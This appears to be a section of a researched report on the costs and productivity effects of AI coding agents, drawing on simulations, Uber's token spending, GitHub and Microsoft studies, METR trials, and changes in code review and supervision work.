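The formula so far leaves out the cost of errors found after a change is merged. In summer, a hurried reviewer might approve the invoice fix that subtracts four hours from the server's clock, and the firm would pay for the wrong dates in winter, when the difference is five hours.

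Let *q* be the extra probability that an agent's accepted change contains an escaped bug, compared with an engineer's, and let *L* be the average loss from such a bug. Escaped bugs then add *p* × *q* × *L* to the expected cost of using the agent. On the four-hour ticket the agent saves $318 before this cost, and the saving disappears once *q* × *L* reaches $454. If a bug costs $25,000, the agent is cheaper only if its changes contain an escaped bug less than 1.8 percentage points more often than the engineer's. If a bug costs $300,000, the limit is 0.15 points. If a bug costs $150, the agent is cheaper even if every change it makes contains one.

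*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates teams of people and agents. It prices a minor bug at two hours of an engineer's time, or $100 to $250. It sets the cost of a major bug at $25,000 in a simple web application and $300,000 in a large company's system, about the reported cost of an hour's outage in each case. In safety-critical software, such as a medical device, a major bug costs $7 million. Security bugs cost from $48,000 to $120 million, the latter being what the 2017 WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service.

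### What a simulated team spends

Herbold simulates two years of a project in weekly steps, with new features arriving each week. Developers first spend time on meetings, on supervising agents and on problems that agents have passed back, then code in the hours that remain. Both people and agents add bugs. Automated tests, reviewing agents and security-auditing agents catch some of them, and any bug still in the software at a release escapes to users. Herbold then searches for the cheapest team that keeps up with the work, counting salaries, tokens and the losses from escaped bugs. He repeats the search for 432 scenarios that vary developer skill, project speed, agent quality and price, bug cost, and the rate at which the code becomes harder to maintain.

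Escaped bugs were the largest cost, so the cheapest teams spent an average of 61 percent of their agent budget on finding bugs: 33 percent on security audits, 24 percent on code review and 4 percent on writing tests. They spent 28 percent on writing features. Developers with capable agents spent most of their coding time fixing the bugs found.

The agents' ability mattered far more than the price of their tokens. Teams with the best agents were cheaper than teams without agents in 98.8 percent of the scenarios that Herbold could compare, and the typical team without agents cost six times as much. Teams with the weakest agents were cheaper in only 55.6 percent of scenarios. When Herbold made tokens 33 times as expensive for equally weak agents, the cost of a feature rose by only about a quarter.

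The results are only as good as the inputs, some of which rest on data and some on guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New features a week | 3, 12 or 75, plus an extreme case of 1,000 | Counted in 1,000 popular GitHub projects, except the extreme case |
| Time for a mid-level developer to write a feature | 2 hours | METR's estimate for benchmark tasks |
| Supervising one agent | 2.5 hours a week | Assumed, because early data show that developers seldom interrupt agents |
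| Tokens for an agent to write a feature | 2 million read, 40,000 written | Assumed, with a vendor's figures as a guide |
| Bugs per feature, mid-level developer | 0.12 | Worked back from a company's report that AI adds 1.7 times as many issues as people |
| Bugs per feature, agents | 0.20, 0.05 or 0.03 | Failure rates on SWE-bench Verified |
| Cost of an escaped bug | $100 to $120 million | Industry surveys and single incidents |

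Two of these inputs largely determine the main findings, and the first is the agents' bug rate. Because the middle and best agents fail few tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI had already dropped as unreliable, Herbold assumes they add fewer bugs than a senior developer, who adds 0.08 per feature. If the best agents add as many bugs as the weakest are assumed to, the savings mostly disappear. Herbold describes the estimates as optimistic.

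The second is the cost of bugs. In the simulation, 44 percent of bugs are major, a share taken from labels in open-source bug trackers, and each major bug that escapes costs as much as an hour's outage. Under these assumptions, the average escaped bug in a large company's system costs about $200,000. It is hard to believe that nearly half the faults in ordinary business software shut it down for an hour, since faults such as a wrong date on an invoice do not. If bugs cost less, they would still matter, but their cost would no longer dwarf salaries, and the cheapest team would probably spend less on finding them.

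The finding about token prices is more robust, because it holds even when agents are assumed to perform poorly. Herbold has not yet compared the model with real projects, and says that agents' ability to detect bugs and the cost of bugs that escape detection most need checking.

### Why the token bill is hard to predict

The $10 token bill for the four-hour ticket above is an average over very different runs. El-Ramly, a software engineering researcher at Cairo University, cites evidence that repeated runs of the same coding task can differ by a factor of 30 in token use, and that longer runs are not reliably more successful.

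El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes forecasting the bill by estimating the tokens a task needs by itself and multiplying that estimate by two factors. The first allows for retries. If reviewers or automatic checks reject a share *r* of the agent's results, and each rejection leads to *n* further attempts on average, the factor is 1 + *r* × *n*. A 15 percent rejection rate with 1.5 retries per rejection gives about 1.22.

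The second factor allows for growing context. A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the surrounding program has to resend the conversation, the files and the test results each time. If an agent makes 25 calls and each one adds 4,000 tokens, it collects 100,000 tokens, but the model reads 1.3 million. AI companies charge less for text they have recently processed, a discount known as caching, and one study that El-Ramly cites found that caching cut the bill by 41 to 80 percent. *ACEM* represents the growth as a straight line, so the last task in a sequence costs a fixed percentage more than it would on its own. El-Ramly notes that real growth may follow another curve.

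In one invented example, adding a form field uses $0.38 of tokens and about $6.50 of a person's time. In another, a complex feature takes 25 agent actions and $117.50 of people's time. Its tokens would cost $14 without retries or growing context, but with them they cost $35, or 23 percent of the total.

All of these numbers are illustrations. El-Ramly leaves the model's constants as symbols for each firm to fill in from its own records, and has not tested the model on real projects. The examples set a reviewer's hour at $30 and $50. At $160 an hour, the people working on the complex feature would cost $376, and the token share would fall to about 9 percent. The examples also leave out the cost of running the agent's computer and tests. *ACEM* treats this as a separate item, and a firm should add it to *T*.

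### Uber's bill

Uber has disclosed more than most firms about what coding agents cost. The share of its engineers using Claude Code rose from about a third in February 2026 to 84 percent in March, according to a Forbes report cited by Quartz. In April the chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had spent its annual Claude Code budget in four months. He had once used $1,200 of tokens in a two-hour demonstration.

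*Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Uber had encouraged this spending with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by their use of AI. The budget was also set when few people expected agents to spread so fast. The overrun shows that Uber forecast its use badly, but it is weak evidence that the tokens were a bad purchase.

In May, Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect rising token use with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, adding that the company would have to weigh spending on tokens against headcount. On the call about first-quarter results, the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that Uber was slowing hiring to offset its growing investment in AI (Quartz).

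Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month on each AI coding tool. *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026) puts the cost of an engineer who used two tools to the limit at $36,000 a year, about 11 percent of the $330,000 median pay for Uber software engineers in the United States, according to Levels.fyi. The cap is only an upper limit on spending, though Willison takes it as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber. Typical bills before the cap were $150 to $250 a month, and only the heaviest users reached $500 to $2,000. At $160 an hour, saving an engineer 75 minutes a month covers a $200 bill.

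By August, with the same model throughout, Uber's cost per 1,000 model requests was almost 34 percent below its peak and its cost per session was 52 percent below, according to the company's engineering blog. Measuring from a peak exaggerates the improvement, since costs usually fall somewhat from a peak anyway. Total spending also levelled off. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* dates this to March, Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* to April, and the summary of a senior Uber engineer's talk, QCon San Francisco's *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026), to May. Between February and August, weekly requests to agents grew 9.4-fold and weekly users sevenfold, so most of the growth came from new users, and requests per user rose by only a third.

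Uber achieved this by treating total spending as the product of six terms: users, sessions per user, exchanges per session, model requests per exchange, tokens per request, and price per token. It then reduced several of them separately. To lower the price per token, it tested models on tasks made from 1,075 of its own merged pull requests and sent simpler work to cheaper models. To lower the number of tokens per request, it capped interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens, although some models accept a million.

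Uber also extended the caching discount from five minutes to an hour (Axios). Engineers had often left a session for longer than five minutes, so their next request was billed at full price for the whole conversation again. They can now see what a session is costing while they work, which addresses Macdonald's complaint that people who never see the invoice treat tokens as free.

Axios also reports that agents accounted for more than 70 percent of the code changes submitted at Uber. In May, Khosrowshahi had said that autonomous agents produced about 10 percent of committed code. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show a sevenfold rise. Agents can account for a large share of submissions by making many small changes, and a submitted change may not be merged.

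Calculating the cost of an accepted ticket from Uber's figures would also require the number of changes merged and the hours spent reviewing them. Cheaper requests lower *T*, which was already the smallest part of the four-hour ticket's cost. If the savings came from weaker models that fail more often, the total could rise, since each extra failure on that ticket costs $640 of an engineer's time.

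The slower hiring shows that agents can reduce demand for engineers without being cheaper on any given ticket, because tokens and salaries come out of the same budget. On the figures above, though, token bills look small next to salaries. The pay of one median Uber engineer would cover a typical token bill for about 140 engineers, or the bills of nine engineers who each used two tools up to the limit.

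On 2 September Uber announced that it would cut about 10 percent of its staff. In *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, Khosrowshahi (2026) attributes the decision to excess layers and coordination after years of growth. He also said that AI had partly created a "tailwind" for productivity, according to *Uber's CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The cuts covered corporate jobs in general, so they are weak evidence about engineers who work on tickets.

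### How much firms spend on tokens per engineer

According to El-Ramly, Anthropic reported an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, with most users staying under $30 on any given day. The monthly figure is 0.9 to 1.5 percent of a median developer's cost to an employer. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its tool is cheap, but Uber's typical bills fell in the same range. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, also reported in *ACEM*, nearly a quarter of technology leaders said they were spending $200 to $500 per developer a month, and about 6 percent said they were spending more than $2,000, which would be over 12 percent of the median developer's cost.

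Subscription prices are a poor guide to these costs. Willison paid Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each under plans for individuals, and used about $1,000 of tokens a month from each at metered prices. Large companies can no longer buy such plans. Anthropic has moved from a flat fee to charging by use (Angelo).

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 of tokens. Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that produce those tokens. Spending that much would be worthwhile only if the tokens added at least half an engineer's output, after subtracting the time she spent directing the agents and checking their work.

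Herbold tests the remark and finds it roughly right for some projects. The cheapest simulated teams spent a median of 32 cents on agents for each dollar spent on developers. They spent more than 50 cents when the project moved fast, the agents were capable and bugs cost little, and often less when any of these conditions was missing. These ratios are far higher than those in real firms, partly because the simulated teams start from nothing and hire as few developers as they need, often only part of one person's time, while real firms add agents to their existing staff. The highest ratios also occurred with weak, expensive agents, which usually failed to beat a team of people alone. High spending on tokens can therefore be a sign of waste, and Herbold recommends measuring the cost per delivered feature instead.

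Gartner expects AI coding tokens to cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, according to El-Ramly. At the median salary of about $136,000, that would mean more than $11,000 a month for each developer, over 50 times a typical bill today. An engineer who spent all year specifying and reviewing four-hour tickets, at 0.75 hours each, could handle about 2,440 of them. The agents would use $24,400 of tokens, and she would cost about $293,000. Tokens would cost more than she does only if token spending per ticket were 12 times as high, or if she needed less than four minutes for each ticket. Both are possible, since an agent that checks its own work thoroughly uses more tokens and may need less human review. But the forecast implies that people will spend very little time on each ticket.

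### Forecasts of token prices

Tokens of a given quality have become much cheaper, but total bills have risen. Fortune (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain found token costs halved between December 2024 and 2025, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450 percent. These figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, says this is because firms respond to lower prices by running more agents and generating more code.

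Gartner forecasts that running very advanced models will cost AI companies 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025. It expects customers' bills to fall by less, because agents use far more tokens for each task and AI companies will keep part of the saving (Angelo). Gartner sells advice to the companies that pay these bills, so it has little to gain from telling them that the bills will fall without any effort on their part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March that he expected people to buy intelligence "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water, which suits a seller who expects customers to use more every year.

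Token prices matter less than these forecasts suggest when a firm is deciding who should do a routine ticket. If tokens became 90 percent cheaper, the four-hour ticket would cost $313 instead of $322. If they became ten times as expensive, it would cost $412, still well below the engineer's $640. Cutting specification and review time by 15 minutes would save $40, and raising the agent's success rate from 70 to 80 percent would save $64. Token prices matter more for the half-hour ticket, where a token bill of $8 would make the agent as expensive as the engineer.

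## How much more software ships when code is cheap

A firm that finishes tickets more cheaply can ship more software only if review, testing and release keep up with the code. Demirer and colleagues tested this on GitHub by measuring the effect of AI tools at each stage, from the lines a developer writes to the versions released to users.

### How the GitHub comparison works

Demirer and colleagues combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on GitHub Copilot use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They identified users of other tools from traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had submitted a pull request at the same time one year earlier and had made about as many commits in the preceding eleven weeks. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after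 adoption, when the first burst of experimenting is over.

A comparison with non-users in the same year would have been misleading. Many developers use AI without leaving a public trace, so some supposed non-users would have had the same help. Developers who really didn't use AI might also have been less active to begin with, which would have exaggerated the gain. But a comparison with a year earlier counts anything else that changed on GitHub in the meantime as an effect of AI.

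Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, when they would have produced more anyway. To estimate this error, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed a brief jump in commits and no clear long-run gain. Users of Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, settled at 23 percent more commits. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so 23 percent is a cautious upper limit on the error. By comparison, agents that work beside the developer raised commits by 109 percent.

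### From lines of code to releases

Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent. Agents working beside the developer brought the total gain in commits to about 140 percent, and agents working alone brought it to 180 percent. All three together raised the number of projects a developer worked on by about 50 percent and releases by 30 percent.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agent beside the engineer | Agent left alone | All three |
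|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

More verbose code could explain some of the rise in lines, but not the gains in pull requests or releases. Across GitHub, merged pull requests and new projects have also grown faster than their earlier trend since early 2025, and merged pull requests have sped up more.

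The gain in releases is less certain than the gain in commits. Docker users' releases rose by 12 percent. If that rise came entirely from busy periods, the 20 percent gain for agents working alongside the engineer would shrink to about 8 percent. The result also depends on the tool. Releases rose by 29 percent among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Copilot's comparable agent.

The figures for the busiest developers may be the most relevant to salaried engineers. The average gain gives equal weight to someone who goes from one commit a week to two and someone who goes from 100 to 110. Among the tenth of developers who had committed most, agents working beside the engineer raised commits by about 12 percent. Developers whose projects had released most often saw no increase in releases. However, public activity is an imperfect measure of how busy someone is, since an engineer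 who spends all day on her employer's private code can look idle on GitHub.

Demirer and colleagues had data only on public projects, which excludes the internal and business software that most salaried engineers work on. Everyone in the sample had adopted their tool by the end of 2025. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the stronger models of 2026 may have a larger effect.

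### A fast stage feeding a slow one

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what belongs together. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output is multiplied by:

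[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives one percent more from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra input from the previous stage can replace human effort. When *σ* is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*, which gives *ρ* = −3.

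Suppose a team's agents double the number of changes it writes, while its reviewers work the same hours. Merged changes rise by a factor of (0.75 × 2^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3), or about 1.43. If releases depend on merged changes in the same way, they rise by 25 percent. Writing ten times as many changes would raise merges by only 59 percent, and writing still more would add almost nothing. If *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between writing and review, were 1, ten times as many changes would produce 5.6 times as many merges.

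The example, like the formula, holds reviewers' hours fixed. In a real team, engineers who no longer write the code can use some of the time they save to do reviews, so more of the gain should reach shipped software.

The evidence for the 0.25 is thin. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive, and they fitted two numbers to the results for a single tool, autocomplete. Some of the shrinkage may come from how they measured output. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, which has no AI features, showed a similar decline from stage to stage, with 179 percent more lines, 14 percent more commits and 8 percent more releases, though these estimates are imprecise.

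Another limitation is that the number relates one stage of production to the next, whereas the effect of cheaper agents on jobs depends most on how readily a firm replaces engineers with agents when agents get cheaper. Demirer and colleagues do not estimate that. In their model, writing code by hand and reviewing an agent's code are interchangeable uses of an engineer's time within a single stage, and she chooses whichever produces more. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for job growth depends on engineers and agents being hard to substitute for each other, and the GitHub data do not show whether they are.

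The 0.25 estimate can also change. Agents already increase the number of files, commits and pull requests by far more than expected from the autocomplete figures, probably because they work at those stages directly. If agents could also review changes reliably, extra code would no longer have to wait for people to review it, and a new estimate would probably be higher.

It is also unclear whether review by colleagues is what holds developers back in public projects. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests by users of Claude Code. The developers merged 95 percent of these themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was open for less than half an hour. These developers are more likely to be limited by the time they have to decide what to build and get it ready for users.

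### More apps, no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, monthly releases fell from over 120,000 in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, though the growth began before agents arrived. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no increase.

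Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use of new apps on any marketplace, measured by the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

One explanation is that the extra apps are not very good. Agents make it cheap to write and publish an app, but somebody still has to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. The other is that users aren't finding the good new apps, because search results and recommendations can show only so many. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which is right, and three months may be too short for users to find a new app.

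If quality is the problem, there is paid work for engineers in making the apps better, but if attention is the problem, more engineering will not help. Neither explanation applies directly to ticket work inside a company, where a fix to the invoice date reaches every customer with the next release and does not have to compete for attention.

### What happened inside Microsoft

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, when the company was introducing Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI. Engineers who took up either tool merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted all four months. They already had autocomplete, chat and an agent in their code editors, so the 24 percent is in addition to any gain from those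 tools.

A 24 percent gain would let Microsoft do the same work with about 19 percent fewer engineers if every merged change were worth the same and the company wanted no more of them than before. Both conditions are doubtful. Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers, and Microsoft sells one of the two tools. Even so, this evidence is closer to ticket work by salaried engineers than the GitHub averages are.

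A stronger model may add little to the number of pull requests merged. On 12 June 2026 a US export directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who moved to a newer model in 2026 merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who did not, which could also be due to chance.

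This is weak evidence that better models make no difference. Developers were already merging about 94 percent of their pull requests within a week, so the share could not rise much, and a count does not measure whether the changes were larger or better. The estimate for weekly merges is also consistent with a gain of up to 10 percent. Still, the results suggest that a jump in benchmark scores does not bring a comparable jump in finished work within weeks.

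### Trials that time developers

We can't tell from usage records what the same person would have done without AI, so METR ran an experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, most of them an hour or two long. METR randomly decided whether each task could be done with AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers thought AI had sped them up, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

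The tools dated from February to June 2025, before agents could do most of what they do now. The choice of tasks also mattered. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back large, open-ended tasks and those that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and METR again decided at random when they could use AI. Tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. The margins of error run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new one, so both include no effect.

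METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. The study lost developers who refused to work without AI, as well as many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR did not allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

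Suppose AI saves 5 percent of the time on 70 tasks and 60 percent on another 30, and that all 100 would take equally long by hand. If developers withhold the 30 from a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5 percent, when the true figure is over 21. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts METR's data for both missing tasks and missing developers. This raises the overall speedup from 6 to about 20 percent, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

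METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would make it harder for participants to hold back tasks, but the developers who rely most on AI would be even less likely to volunteer.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is a newer randomised trial, but in a classroom setting. It gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then extended their own program with only the chatbot, and the agent users did little better than the others. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the agent users' better starting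 code, the agent users did worse, probably because they understood that code less well.

The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by December 2026, and an engineer at work would normally have an agent for the second task too. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how fast engineers work today. But it suggests that the time saved on one ticket can understate or overstate the time saved over a series of tickets, depending on who has to change the code next.

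### Why the measurements disagree

Developers' own estimates are much higher than any of these results. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, 87 of them software engineers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains in value.

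The results differ partly because the studies measured different developers at different times. METR timed experienced developers on projects they knew well, while Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers. But experienced programmers may gain more. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024 but raised output by only 3.6 percent, with nearly all the gain going to experienced programmers.

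Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity in the research on AI coding assistants, and a typical study used about five.

The measures can differ widely even for one engineer in one week, and all be correct. Suppose she normally finishes ten tickets in 40 hours. With an agent, she finishes the same ten in 36 hours and spends the other four directing the agent on six small jobs. She would otherwise never have got round to these jobs, and each would have taken her three hours by hand.

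- A trial that timed the ten tickets would find a saving of 10 percent.
- GitHub would show 16 pull requests instead of ten, an increase of 60 percent.
- If a survey asked how long the whole week's work would have taken by hand, she could truthfully answer 58 hours, which makes her almost one and a half times as fast.
- If each small job is worth a tenth of an ordinary ticket, her employer gets 6 percent more value.

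If the firm wants only the ten tickets done, the agent saves a tenth of the engineer's time, regardless of how many pull requests she opens or how fast she feels she is working.

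## How engineers' work is shifting to supervision

An engineer who hands her tickets to agents spends little of the day typing code. Willison estimated in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (April 2026) that he typed only about 5 percent of the code he produced. He gives an agent a couple of minutes of instructions and does something else while it works. He writes much of his code on his phone, sometimes while walking the dog.

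On the invoice ticket, such an engineer would check that the request is clear enough for an agent, add steps to reproduce the bug, start the agent and open the next ticket. A few minutes later, the agent might ask whether credit notes should follow the same rule. She would answer, read the finished change, and merge it, send it back or fix it herself.

Firms differ in how far their engineers have shifted to supervising agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers of production software for businesses usually delegated only small, bounded tasks that an agent could finish in about a minute. They allowed runs of 20 minutes or more mainly for prototypes. By contrast, the software company StrongDM forbids people to review code. Daily use of agents at work rose from 14 percent of respondents in 2025 to 37 percent in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's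 *Agents on a leash* (2026), so most respondents still did not use agents every day.

Engineers also hand over some of the supervision. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers delegated review more than any other supervisory task, and some read a change only after agents had checked it several times. They also used hooks, small programs that run a check at a fixed point in the work. Hooks run even if an agent overlooks its written instructions.

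### Where the hours have gone

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 80 percent of participants in a first survey and 82 percent in a second reported spending less time writing code. The researchers expected that time to shift to testing and review. However, testing also took less time, and review was the only activity that took more, with a modest increase.

Other surveys found a larger shift. ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development* reports that 81 percent of developers surveyed by Harness have spent more time on code review since adopting AI. Harness sells tools for testing and releasing software, so it benefits if firms worry about review time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August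 2026. The median respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week, or 15 to 25 percent of a 40-hour week. That is more than the 10 to 15 percent Monperrus gives for large organisations, but Newman and colleagues invited only people who had recently commented on a colleague's code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers could not determine how much of the rise AI caused. Their lowest estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and their highest is that it caused the whole increase.

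Despite the gain, the developers were active on more days, 15.2 a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside working hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, and new features to 2.1 times. Without records from the issue tracker, He and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra fixes corrected old faults or new ones that agents had introduced.

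Herbold's simulation shows how bug fixing could come to dominate developers' coding. In the cheapest teams with the most capable agents, developers spent a median of 88 to 90 percent of their coding time on bugs and left new features to the agents. These figures cover only coding time, and they depend on Herbold's very high estimates of what escaped bugs cost.

### How many tickets one person can supervise

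Agents can work in parallel, but every change needs some of a person's attention. Specifying and reviewing the four-hour ticket priced earlier took 45 minutes. If an engineer has six usable hours a day, she can handle eight such tickets, however many agents she runs. If each ticket takes an agent an hour, two agents are enough to keep her busy. Twenty agents would finish the tickets sooner, but their changes would then wait for her review.

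Eight a day assumes that the agent always succeeds. If she does each failed ticket by hand, the average time per accepted ticket follows from the earlier cost formula, without wages and tokens:

engineer's hours = specifying and reviewing + (1 − success rate) × hours by hand

The table applies this to tickets that take four hours by hand. The last column shows how many engineers could do the work that ten did before.

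| Specifying and reviewing | Agent's success rate | Engineer's time per accepted ticket | Tickets a day | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | 4 hours | 1.5 | 10 |
| 45 minutes | 100% | 0.75 hours | 8 | 1.9 |
| 45 minutes | 90% | 1.15 hours | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 45 minutes | 70% | 1.95 hours | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 1.7 hours | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 45 minutes | 50% | 2.75 hours | 2.2 | 6.9 |

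On half-hour tickets, quicker review matters more than a higher success rate, because ten more points of success save only three minutes.

A firm can't shorten review at will, however. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that people should read no more than 200 lines of code an hour if they want to find faults. At that rate, half an hour covers at most 100 lines. A change of 400 lines would take two hours to review, and at a 70 percent success rate the ticket would take 3.45 hours of people's time, barely less than doing the work by hand.

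Six usable hours a day may also be too many for supervising agents. *Why working with AI agents is so tiring* (2026) puts the sustainable amount at roughly four hours, and Steve Yegge, a veteran engineer who worked intensively with agents for months, arrived at three to four. This limit makes no difference when agents succeed on 70 percent of tickets, because the engineer supervises for 2.3 hours and spends the rest of her day on the tickets they failed. More reliable agents would leave her with more of the tiring work. If they always succeeded, she would only supervise, and four hours would allow her five tickets instead of eight.

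### When ten engineers become five

According to the table, five engineers can do the work of ten if agents finish 70 percent of four-hour tickets. This assumes that the ten worked only on such tickets and that the firm wants no more tickets completed than before.

Most teams have work besides tickets. If tickets take half of a ten-engineer team's time and agents do not speed up the rest, the firm still needs seven or eight people. If each ticket takes an engineer only half an hour, the firm needs nine, because specifying the task and reviewing the agent's work take almost as long as doing it. A small team also has to cover holidays and night-time failures, and keep someone who understands each part of the program.

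The effect of AI also depends on the age of the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, using AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022. In older projects the gain was 12 percent, which could be due to chance. With these gains, the firm could have kept output the same with about seven engineers instead of ten on the new projects, and about nine instead of ten on the old ones.

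The company used the added capacity to produce more. Its total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level while the number per developer doubled, so about 50% more people must have been submitting changes. Some may have been new hires, and others existing staff who had rarely written code. One company with a public target and unlimited budgets for AI tools isn't representative, but its experience shows that a team need not shrink when output per engineer doubles.

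### Reviewing more than people can read

The same company's reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the average reviewer had twice as many to review. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If every change were of median size and a reviewer read 200 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would have taken 3.7 hours before the target and 13.5 hours in April 2026.

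The company shifted much of its code review to AI tools. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People commented on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent, and still approved about half without comment. Reviewers may have read the code they approved without comment, but the typical reviewer now gave twice as many of these approvals a month and wrote no more comments than before.

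This had no visible effect on quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages, faults that customers found, or how hard the code had become to maintain.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56 percent of developers said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Sixty percent saw oversized changes more often, and 13 percent saw them less often. Respondents also said developers were more often unable to explain their own changes. One engineer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it.

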